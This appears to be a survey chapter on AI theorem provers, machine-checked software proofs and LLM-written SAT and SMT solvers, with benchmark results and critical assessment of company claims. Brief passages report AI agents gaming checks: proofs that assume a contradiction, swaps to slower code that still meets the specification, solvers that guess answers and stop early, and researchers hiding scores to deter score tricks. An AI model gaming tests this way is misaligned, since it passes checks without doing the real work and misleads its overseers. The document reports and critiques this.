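The Putnam competition of December 2025 gave a better comparison, because its problems were too new to be in anyone's training data. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that an open, general agent proved all 12. Most took the agent less than three hours each, but the one that Seed-Prover 1.5 missed took 34 hours.

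AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom Math, also solved all 12 problems. ZenML describes it as a set of language models, trained by reinforcement learning on Lean data, that split goals into smaller ones and learn to backtrack from dead ends. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the system had solved eight problems when the competition ended and needed several more days for the other four. ZenML compares its perfect score of 120 with the best human score of 110, but the system didn't beat the students under the same conditions.

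The same problem can have proofs of very different lengths. AxiomProver's proof of problem A3 is 1,333 lines long, Seed-Prover 1.5's is 927 and Numina-Lean-Agent's is 422. Lean accepts all three, but people would probably find the shortest one easiest to read and maintain.

Axiom has published its Putnam proofs, so anyone can check them in Lean, but the running times and the claim that AxiomProver worked autonomously come from the company alone. More independent evidence comes from lean-eval, a public benchmark of hard formalisation problems hosted by Lean. Outside participants submit solutions, and a program checks them. In September 2026, AxiomProver was first on Lean's leaderboard, with 264 problems solved.

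Harmonic's system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same standard with proofs in ordinary language. In The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025), Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, says the company can "guarantee that there's no hallucinations" in the areas Aristotle covers. That is a reasonable claim about the validity of the proofs, which Harmonic has published, but a valid proof doesn't show that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

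### PutnamBench, from one problem to all of them

In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that sells verification tools, announced that its prover, Aleph, had solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. The company said the best provers had been solving less than 2% "as recently as last summer".

The second claim is wrong. George Tsoukalas announced PutnamBench in July 2024 and reported that the provers tested had solved only one of its 640 Lean problems (Tsoukalas, 2024). But in July 2025, *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported solving 201 of 657, or 31%, in the prover's lowest-compute setting. Some other models from 2025 scored below 2%, but they weren't the best available that summer.

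The May announcement also reported an old result. Logical Intelligence's *aleph prover* (2025) gave a score of 500 at the end of November, and the company had reached 668 by 6 January.

| Date | Prover | Problems solved | Computing per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best at launch | 1 of 640 | not given |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover, light setting | 201 of 657 | not given |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | $23 on average |
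| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 of 660 | 10 H20-days |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | $54 on average |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | $68 on average |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | $74 on average |

(Aleph's costs are averages over the problems it solved.)

Aleph's later gains came largely from spending more on the unsolved problems. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the first run had a limit of $100 per problem, the second $300 and the third $1,000. The 31 problems that Aleph solved in the third run cost an average of $349 each. The company's claim that Aleph made "a single attempt per problem" is true only within each run, since later runs retried unsolved problems.

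In the final run, the cheapest proof cost nine cents and the most expensive $1,469. The whole benchmark cost about $50,000. On average, a proof had 924 lines and took about six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean, though one took 37,061 calls.

The scores have some independent confirmation. Logical Intelligence submitted the January results to PutnamBench's creators for verification, and the leaderboard that *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* reproduces lists the score of 668. The company reports that it submitted the results for the complete set on 25 August and that they appeared on the leaderboard the same day. The costs and running times are the company's own figures, and because Aleph wasn't publicly available in August, outsiders couldn't repeat the run.

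Aleph also had access to each problem in English, and found 28 whose Lean statements didn't match the English. It proposed corrections, people at the company checked them, and PutnamBench's creators accepted them all.

### Formalising existing mathematics

Competition problems have short statements, and the prover has to find the proof. In a large formalisation, the task is to translate a published proof into Lean, along with the definitions and earlier results it depends on. Until recently this took teams of people years.

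One such team had spent two years formalising Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. tried its agent, Gauss, on the same proof. Scientific American reports that Gauss produced the entire formalisation, which surprised both the company and the team. A timeline published by Lean shows that Gauss had also formalised the proof for 24 dimensions by March 2026.

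In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude's agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib has. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof.

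Anthropic says humans gave the agents occasional high-level guidance. But about 7% of the proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from earlier attempts, so the 11 days probably don't cover all the work. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* adds that the proof uses files from an existing project at Imperial College London, and that an earlier run stalled because the agents lost track of the state of their work. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a tool built by outside collaborators. It keeps a shared record of which theorems depend on which, so that many agents can run at once without overwriting each other's work.

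Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Imperial College project, backed the result, saying that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". The 11 days and the small amount of human guidance are Anthropic's claims.

Axiom announced an even larger formalisation in November 2026. The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields, which mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that Axiom's agents translated its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. (The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Understanding AI reported the same month is slightly longer, at 17 million lines.)

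That is about 2,100 lines per page, compared with about 100,000 per page for Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The difference is unsurprising, because the Stacks Project contains much of its own background, while Wiles's paper relies on a great deal of mathematics published elsewhere, and Claude also had to formalise whatever part of that wasn't already in Mathlib.

Axiom's staff gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find many of their own tasks. At first, one of the company's Lean experts taught the agents what good formal mathematics looks like. The company says the hardest part was keeping thousands of connected definitions and theorems consistent.

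Mehta's article mentions no check by anyone outside Axiom, so for now we have only the company's word that the whole Stacks Project has a faithful Lean version. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions in the code, but someone still has to compare those definitions with the originals, which is a large job for a work of this size. If the translation is good, it could be more useful than any single proof, because Lean users previously had very little algebraic geometry to build on.

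### New results, and how many come with Lean proofs

AI systems now also prove results that nobody had proved before. In Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, says that AxiomProver has sometimes produced a complete Lean proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours without help.

Other results needed more human work. A theorem about polynomials in three variables, on Axiom Math's list of publications, took weeks of collaboration between people and the AI. For a result about the Collatz conjecture, however, staff asked AxiomProver to formalise and improve an existing theorem, and the company says AxiomProver found the improvement by itself.

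The list also shows that "verified in Lean" can mean different things. Axiom describes one of its proofs as having an end-to-end formal certificate. AxiomProver checked another result, about how quickly a way of shuffling cards mixes the deck, "assuming existing literature", so the theorem depends on published results that can be wrong. While formalising a published proof about finite groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to one of its claims and had to develop a different argument.

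In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its model Astra. People used the model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens.

The next month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company said the model found the solution in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. But a study described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper, although the study's lead author thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem.

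On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much direction the model received.

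About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said about half the results were published without full verification. That would suggest a slightly higher share with Lean proofs, but the two figures may count different things. Either way, about half or more had no complete machine-checked proof.

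Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two, which depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors among those without Lean proofs.

The share with Lean proofs can also be much lower in a particular field. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own area, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had been formally verified in Lean.

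## Can AI prove that software is correct?

AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs for most of the small programs in the standard benchmarks. In 2026 they also wrote proofs for an operating-system kernel, a just-in-time compiler and other real software. In those larger projects, people still decided what to prove, and often how to organise the proof.

### How program proofs differ from mathematics

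A mathematical theorem stays proved, but a proof that a program is correct may need revising when the program changes. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank program whose specification says that a new account starts with a balance of zero. If a programmer replaces the list of accounts with a faster data structure, the specification stays the same, but someone has to redo every part of the proof that relied on how the list worked.

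Most software also changes values in memory. If a program sets x to 1 and then y to 2, x is still 1, unless x and y are two names for the same place. Separation logic handles this by letting a proof treat separate regions of memory independently. Concurrency, where several threads of a program run at once, is harder still. Two threads that each add 1 to a counter can both read 5 and both write 6, so one addition is lost. A proof has to cover every order in which the threads' steps can happen. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) says that proving one lemma in Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, can take an expert hours or even days.

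A proof about a compiler depends on that project's own definitions and lemmas, which a prover may never have seen, whereas a proof about a Putnam problem can rely almost entirely on Mathlib. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 proof tasks from 23 Lean projects. In the two largest projects, the definitions and theorem statements averaged about 2.9 million tokens, far more than a language model can read at once. Goedel-Prover-V2, which had done well on PutnamBench for an open model, solved about 5% of the tasks, while Gemini-3-Pro, a general-purpose model, solved 35%.

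Someone also has to write the specification, a precise statement of what the software should do. Most software has never had one, whereas mathematicians usually know which statement they want to prove. In the New York Times, Metz writes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

### Solvers and explicit proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean generating code from a formal specification, together with a proof that the code meets it. In one of their tasks, the program has to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, with the lowest digit first. The list [1, 0, 1] stands for 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 and [1, 1] stands for 3, so the program could return [0, 0, 0, 1], which stands for 8. The specification says that if both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, then so does the output, and

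value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b).

A natural solution works through the digits and carries, as people do on paper. Let Aₖ and Bₖ be the values of the first k digits of the inputs, Rₖ the value of the k digits written so far, and c the current carry. The invariant is

Rₖ + c · 2ᵏ = Aₖ + Bₖ.

At the next position, the program adds the two input digits and c, and expresses the total as d + 2c′, where d is the new digit and c′ is the new carry. Multiplying this equation by 2ᵏ and adding it to the invariant gives the same formula for k + 1. When no digits remain, the program writes the last carry as an extra digit, so the result has the right value.

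In Dafny, the model writes this invariant beside the loop and leaves the rest to the SMT solver, adding intermediate claims only where the solver cannot complete the proof without them. Verus works similarly for Rust, a language widely used for systems software. It must also check machine-level details, such as whether each number fits in its reserved space.

In Lean, the model would usually state the invariant as a lemma and prove it by induction, choosing the tactics for each case. Some tactics automate much of the proof, but the model still has to write more than in Dafny.

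### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They tested nine language models on most of the specifications that passed their quality checks. A model usually had five tries at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
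|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the last column, which no single model achieved.

The three rates also come from different mixes of problems. In Lean, 603 of the 2,361 tasks used a new feature for reasoning about programs that the models had hardly seen, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without those tasks, Lean's rate would be about 33%. The researchers also left 4,006 easier Lean tasks out of the main figure because their specifications were weak. Including them would have raised that figure to about 36%.

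Many of the problems appeared in all three languages, but language models had translated the specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. Some of the original specifications were also faulty. The Lean versions of one set of problems came from the CLEVER benchmark, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) later reported arguably wrong specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 entries. The models solved 8% of that set in Lean and 93% in Dafny, and CLEVER's faulty specifications may explain part of that gap.

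The ranking of the languages can even change. On 62 problems about arithmetic with very large numbers, including the addition task above, the models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at "pure Dafny verification" rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. This was an easier task on a different benchmark, DafnyBench, in which models received 782 existing programs and only had to add the annotations that the verifier needed. The 68% was the score of one model, Claude Opus 3, in June 2024, while the 96% again combines several models. It is fairer to compare single models, and the best one in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89%, which is still a large improvement.

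### The same algorithms in three languages

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using matching specifications, written by experts, in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms. These algorithms were harder than most earlier vericoding tasks, and many depend on a property of a whole data structure. For example, a red-black tree stays balanced partly because every path from the root to the bottom passes the same number of black nodes. Proving that one rearrangement of a few nodes keeps them in order is fairly easy, but a proof about inserting an item has to show that all paths in the tree still have equal numbers of black nodes.

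| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny still led in the fairer test, while Verus beat Lean on one model and tied with it on the other. The researchers traced many of the failures to the languages. In Dafny, the models usually wrote valid code and could work on the logic. In Verus, they often made syntax errors, and in Lean they sometimes used tactics or lemmas that didn't exist. Using the same specifications for all three languages may also have made Lean harder, because the shared definitions weren't always in the form a Lean user would choose.

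These scores count only solutions that another language model judged to implement the requested algorithm. Before that check, Gemini-3 Flash scored 55.8% in Dafny. Some rejected solutions passed verification only by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others used a simpler, slower algorithm that still met the specification.

Lean's low scores also reflect how the researchers ran the models. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) returned to 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. Newer models from American companies did about as well as the old ones when run with the original method and no extended reasoning. But GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks when run as an agent that could search Mathlib and make up to 50 model calls per task. Having to write explicit proofs is evidently not much of a barrier on small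 programs if the agent gets enough feedback.

### Scores on Verina and VeriSoftBench

*Verina* (2025) is a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean that covers writing code, specifications and proofs. *P³* (2026) describes an academic system that plans the program and its proof together to avoid choosing code that is hard to verify. With Gemini-3-Pro, its success rate was 72.0%, compared with 60.8% for writing the program first and proving it afterwards.

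The companies report higher scores. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports 96.8%. Logical Intelligence reports 100% for Aleph and says the benchmark's creators confirmed the score.

The highest scores on VeriSoftBench come from *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026). Lwin tested general coding agents and a framework developed at Astrio Labs, Lwin's own company.

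| Benchmark | System | Solved | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | P³ with Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.6% | *P³* |
| Verina | Aristotle | 96.8% | Harmonic |
| Verina | Aleph | 100% | Logical Intelligence |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Aristotle | 69 | Xin and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Aleph | 94 | Logical Intelligence |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 to 97 | Lwin |
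| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 99 to 100 | Lwin |

(The ranges are for low and very high reasoning effort, without Lwin's framework. With the framework, both agents solved all 100 tasks at either level of effort.)

All the VeriSoftBench scores in the table are for 100 of its 500 tasks. Xin and colleagues chose those 100 because they could adapt them to the software that Aristotle required. These versions of the tasks are easier because the prover also sees the earlier lemmas in the same file. On all 500, the best model they tested, Gemini-3-Pro, solved 41% when given only the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 35% when given as much of the project as would fit. Lwin didn't run the other 400 tasks, so we don't know how close today's agents are to solving the full benchmark.

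Some of the accepted proofs are also incomplete. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks at very high effort, but only 89 of its proofs relied solely on Lean's standard axioms. The benchmark allows a proof to use other lemmas from the same project, some of which have incomplete proofs themselves.

The software used to run a model also affects how many tasks it solves. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks in OpenAI's Codex but only 67 in the open-source program OpenCode.

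### Whole repositories

In Vero, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, an agent gets a whole repository of connected files and has to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The benchmark has 43 repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 27 repositories with a 90-minute limit on each. It proved 87% of the specifications, but the ones it missed often shared an invariant that it hadn't found.

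In 80 of the 82 completed runs, the agent proved a lemma and used it for at least two specifications, so the successful proofs resembled software libraries more than lists of separate answers. Agents did worse on specifications where GPT-5.5's own solution had needed a chain of extra lemmas. When agents wrote both code and proofs, the other runs succeeded on 84% of the specifications that had needed no extra lemmas and on 51% of those that had needed a chain of four or more.

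Being able to choose the code sometimes helped agents finish the proofs. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, and proved everything. The simpler programs were less efficient, so an agent has a reason to write slow code when the specification doesn't cover speed.

### Proofs for real software

This work used to take a long time. Kan and colleagues say CompCert, a verified C compiler, had been in development for roughly 20 years by 2026. That is calendar time and includes work on the compiler itself, so we can't compare it directly with the time an agent spends on one proof.

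Three projects give an idea of how much human help agents need. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a researcher's first use of a language model to develop a formal proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), two researchers verified xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. *SafeJIT* (2026) is about a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program is running. Agents wrote both the compiler and the proof.

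| Project | What the agents proved | Time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler proof | Compilation preserves a program's meaning | 5 days | 114 prompts |
| xv6 | The compiled kernel's functions meet their specifications | 102 days | 6,058 prompts |
| SafeJIT | Memory safety, including that of the code it generates | 4 weeks | One researcher guiding the agents |

The surviving records contain about 59 prompts a day from the xv6 researchers, and the true number is higher because the software had deleted some older records. Most were short instructions, such as to finish the proof for one function. In the longer ones, the researchers told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. Using the agents took less typing than writing the proof by hand would have, but it still required people who could design a proof.

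Memory safety is also a much weaker property than correctness. A just-in-time compiler can be memory-safe and still generate code that calculates the wrong answer.

Kan and colleagues built a system that proved lemmas without human help. It gave Claude Code one lemma at a time, checked the result with Rocq, and returned any errors, for up to 30 tries. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris, and all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries. Human proofs of these lemmas were already public, so the model could have memorized some of them. The system also proved all 72 lemmas it was given that nobody had yet carried over to the Lean version of Iris, which is better evidence that it can do more than repeat existing proofs.

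But people had already designed Iris and divided its theory into those lemmas. On Vero, agents had the most trouble finding the right lemmas, so the perfect score doesn't show that an agent could have built Iris from scratch.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) also compared an agent with human experts, both working from the same specifications. Without hints, the agent wrote 27,993 lines of proof, compared with the experts' 33,502. It relied more on the solver and less on chains of equations, which made its proofs shorter but harder to read.

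Results for seL4 were more modest. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that proved theorems whose human proofs made up 36% of the proof lines in its test set. The researchers estimate that it would save experts 71% of their effort, but they got this figure by giving the system the beginning of each expert's finished proof and letting it complete the rest. An engineer working on a new theorem couldn't be sure that their first steps would lead to a proof, so the real saving could be smaller.

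The largest project so far is by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, which is too much for anyone to read, so users have to rely on the proof checker and on whoever reads the specifications.

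Companies' estimates of the labour they save deserve more caution. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports translating all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two days of human work, and the company estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 years.

Harmonic announced in October 2026 that Aristotle could verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog. According to CNA, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle had rebuilt part of the lab's reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. But CNA didn't report which properties Aristotle proved about the new software, so we can't tell how much assurance the proof gives.

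Software that has been proven correct can also contain serious mistakes if the specification is incomplete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. One program passed every proof obligation even though it derived cryptographic keys with parts in the wrong order. The developers needed weaker methods to find such defects, such as tests with known results, trials with other software and human review.

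### Repairing proofs

A proof can stop working even if nobody changes the code. Verification tools use rules of thumb to search for proofs, and a new version may miss one that the old version found. Quentin Ochem, the chief product officer of AdaCore, which makes tools for SPARK, had this problem with code for copying data securely in memory. He had proved it correct seven years earlier, but the latest prover could not complete the proof.

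In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) says he kept postponing the repair of a broken proof because he expected it to take several days. He knew how to do it: find the checks that failed, give the prover more time, and add intermediate claims where necessary. By his account, an AI agent then finished the repair in about an hour with a few high-level hints. He also asked the agent to make the proof easier to check, and it cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

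This was a favourable case because the code was already correct and contained detailed specifications and many of the reasons they held. The prover's output also showed the agent exactly which checks still failed.

It is harder to keep a proof up to date while the program is changing. SafeJIT offers some evidence that agents can do this. After the first version, which took about ten working days, the agents added objects, automatic memory management and several optimisations. They developed each feature separately and merged it only when the memory-safety proof covered the whole program again.

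Developers also need to know how often such updates fail and how much they cost, and a few successful projects aren't enough to show this. Vero doesn't test maintenance, which Ye and colleagues suggest as a subject for future benchmarks.

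## What has machine learning done for solvers, model checking, synthesis and hardware?

Language models can now write SAT solvers that beat the best general-purpose ones on many families of formulas. In model checking, small neural networks have helped prove properties of chip designs that established tools couldn't settle in five hours. Learned invariants have brought smaller gains, and for hardware assertions even measuring success is hard.

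### Guessing the answer or guiding the solver

A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of several conditions holds. Take these three:

(a or b),  (not a or c),  (not a or not c).

Suppose the solver guesses that a is true. The second clause then forces c to be true and the third forces it to be false. This conflict means a must be false, so the solver withdraws its guess and adds "not a" as a new clause. The first clause then forces b to be true, which satisfies the formula. Modern solvers repeat this cycle of guessing, following forced values and learning from conflicts. They also restart from time to time, according to *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, a 2026 evaluation of language models on such formulas.

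Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, tried to do without this procedure. They trained a neural network, NeuroSAT, on random formulas labelled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. When run for more rounds, it could solve larger formulas than it had seen in training, and it also worked on small graph-colouring problems. But they reported that it couldn't compete with the best conventional solvers, and a checker can't confirm a prediction that a formula is unsatisfiable unless a proof comes with it.

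A learned model's mistakes do less harm inside a conventional solver, where the model can suggest which variable to guess next. In the example, trying "a is false" first would have avoided the conflict. Trying "a is true" added a few steps but led to the same answer.

A model can also choose between whole solvers, as SATzilla did. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) explains why this can help so much. Clause learning can need exponentially long refutations for constraints about whether sums are odd or even. A method from linear algebra solves these constraints quickly but can't handle other kinds. In every SAT Competition so far, a selector that always picked the fastest available solver would have beaten the winner.

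### Solvers written by language models

Early attempts let a language model change only a few parts of a solver. In AutoSAT, the model rewrote some of the rules of thumb in a simplified solver. Sun reports that the resulting solver beat MiniSat, a classic solver, on 12 of 19 data sets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let agents edit entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. One Claude model planned each change and another wrote the code. The system then ran each new version on the 400 formulas from that year's competition, which took about an hour on 800 processors. It used the results to plan the next change.

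After 70 rounds, the researchers tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which had not been used to evolve them. The best one solved 347, compared with 334 for that year's winner and 331 for the runner-up. The researchers ran these tests themselves, on hardware that let the winner solve seven more formulas than its official score. Yu and colleagues present the result as a victory over human-designed solvers, but Green and colleagues point out that the developers of the 2025 winner had also used a language model.

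The agents needed firm rules. In a preliminary trial without the researchers' fixed instructions, 7 of 20 rounds produced a faulty solver and another 8 a much slower one. Some versions guessed that a formula was satisfiable and stopped early. The researchers also withheld the competition's main score from the agents for the first 33 rounds, because they worried that the agents would find tricks to raise it without improving the solver.

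Nobody has to prove a solver correct if each of its answers can be checked. For a satisfiable formula, a checker tests whether the solver's values make every clause true. For an unsatisfiable one, the solver has to write a proof, often a list of learned clauses that ends in a contradiction. In our example, a checker can confirm the clause "not a" by setting a to true and following the forced values to the conflict.

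SATLUTION's developers applied both checks before measuring a new version's speed. The SAT Competition requires such evidence from every solver in its main track, and now has separate sub-tracks for solvers that AI generated or tuned (*Competition Tracks*). A formula counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time, and a solver that gives wrong values is disqualified (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*).

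### A separate solver for every kind of formula

Because the checks don't depend on the solver's design, Green and colleagues could let agents write new solvers from scratch. They took 31,809 formulas from more than 20 years of competitions. The formulas fall into 189 families by origin, and the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a solver for each family. The agent could test its solver on 80% of the family's formulas. The researchers held back the other 20% to compare the solver with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the first 80%.

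The specialised solvers won on 121 of the 189 families. Their scores, which combine speed with a penalty for unsolved formulas, were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better including the time for checking answers. A solver cost about $37 and took an hour and a half to produce.

Many of these solvers identified the problem that a formula encoded. One detected formulas that describe placing rooks on a chessboard, counted the rooks and rows, and proved that there were too many rooks to fit. A general solver uses only the clauses, so it can spend a very long time trying arrangements.

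Specialising can also make a solver perform worse. On one family, the agent's solver scored 917 times better than the best general one before proof checking but about 3.6 times worse after it. The solver had a quick way to write proofs, but those proofs took very long to check. On another family, its score was about 10,000 times worse because the test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, which the agent hadn't seen in training.

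The checkers also caught a bug that testing would probably have missed. A solver for chip-routing problems read its input in blocks of 64 kilobytes. If a minus sign fell at the end of a block, the solver dropped it, turning "not x" into "x". The mistake showed up only when the researchers ran the solver on formulas from another problem family and the checker rejected its answer. Six other rejections were false alarms, caused by a bug in a program that prepares proofs for the checker. Such a bug shouldn't let a wrong answer through, because a formally verified checker still does the final check.

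It is less clear how much this helps people who verify real systems. Green and colleagues tried specialised solvers in five existing tools. On new problems, the specialised solvers beat the tools' own solvers in two, both of which check whether two circuits are equivalent, but not in the software verifiers CBMC and Kani. CBMC and Kani normally use their solvers' answers without proofs, so they save the time that the specialised solvers spend writing them. They also reuse work from one query to the next, which the specialised solvers couldn't do.

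Green and colleagues say a solver combining more than a hundred of their prototypes won "the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They probably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas, since their table lists a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group that competed, also names satsuma-iter+kissat as the winner of the main track, with 276 formulas solved.

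### SMT solvers

*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes an SMT solver for linear arithmetic whose code was written entirely by agents. On a standard set of problems, it solved more than either OpenSMT or Yices did with default settings. The researchers had tuned their own solver's settings, so the comparison somewhat favours it. They used plagiarism detectors to compare its code with that of four existing solvers and found no meaningful overlap, though the model may still have learned from those solvers' code.

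A less drastic option is to change a solver's settings and leave its code alone. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), agents tried different options for cvc5, a leading solver, and used the measured results to decide what to try next. They improved its performance in several of the competition's categories. In *SolSearch*, Sheng and Huang (2025) reported an 11% better score for the solver Z3 after a language model modified its strategies.

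SMT solvers need to be correct as well as fast, and errors are a real concern. The developers of the new arithmetic solver found several bugs in it by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. Established solvers have bugs too. *Once4All* (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas, and reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, 43 of which the solvers' developers confirmed. A tool that accepts an SMT solver's verdict without a proof is exposed to bugs like these, whoever wrote the solver.

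### Neural networks as proofs in model checking

In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues used neural networks to prove properties about what a chip must keep doing forever. Their example is a controller that fills a buffer with up to seven data packets, one at a time, then empties it the same way and starts again. One property to prove is that the buffer becomes full again and again, however long the chip runs, which a test can't show because every test ends.

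Let c be the number of packets, and define

V = 8 − c while the buffer is filling,  V = 8 + c while it is emptying.

As the buffer fills from 0 to 7, V falls from 8 to 1. The next step takes out a packet and raises V to 14. V then falls to 8 as the buffer empties. So V falls at every step except the one just after the buffer has been full. Since V is a whole number that never drops below 1, it can't keep falling forever, and the buffer must eventually become full again.

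V is a ranking function, as is n − i, the quantity used in the first section to show that the summing loop stops. Finding a ranking function for a real design can be hard, and Giacobbe and colleagues train a small neural network to serve as one.

First, a standard tool turns the opposite of the desired property into a small state machine that runs alongside the design. Some of its states are marked, and a run violates the property exactly when the machine can pass through marked states infinitely often. If s is the state of the design and q the state of the machine, and one step takes them to s′ and q′, the ranking function has to satisfy

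V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′) on every step,  V(s, q) > V(s′, q′) if q is marked.

No run can then pass through marked states forever, so no run violates the property. To find V, the researchers simulate the design with random inputs and train the network to reduce

max(0, V(s′, q′) − V(s, q) + ε · m(q))

to zero on every step they recorded. Here m(q) is 1 for marked states and 0 for the others, and ε is a small positive margin.

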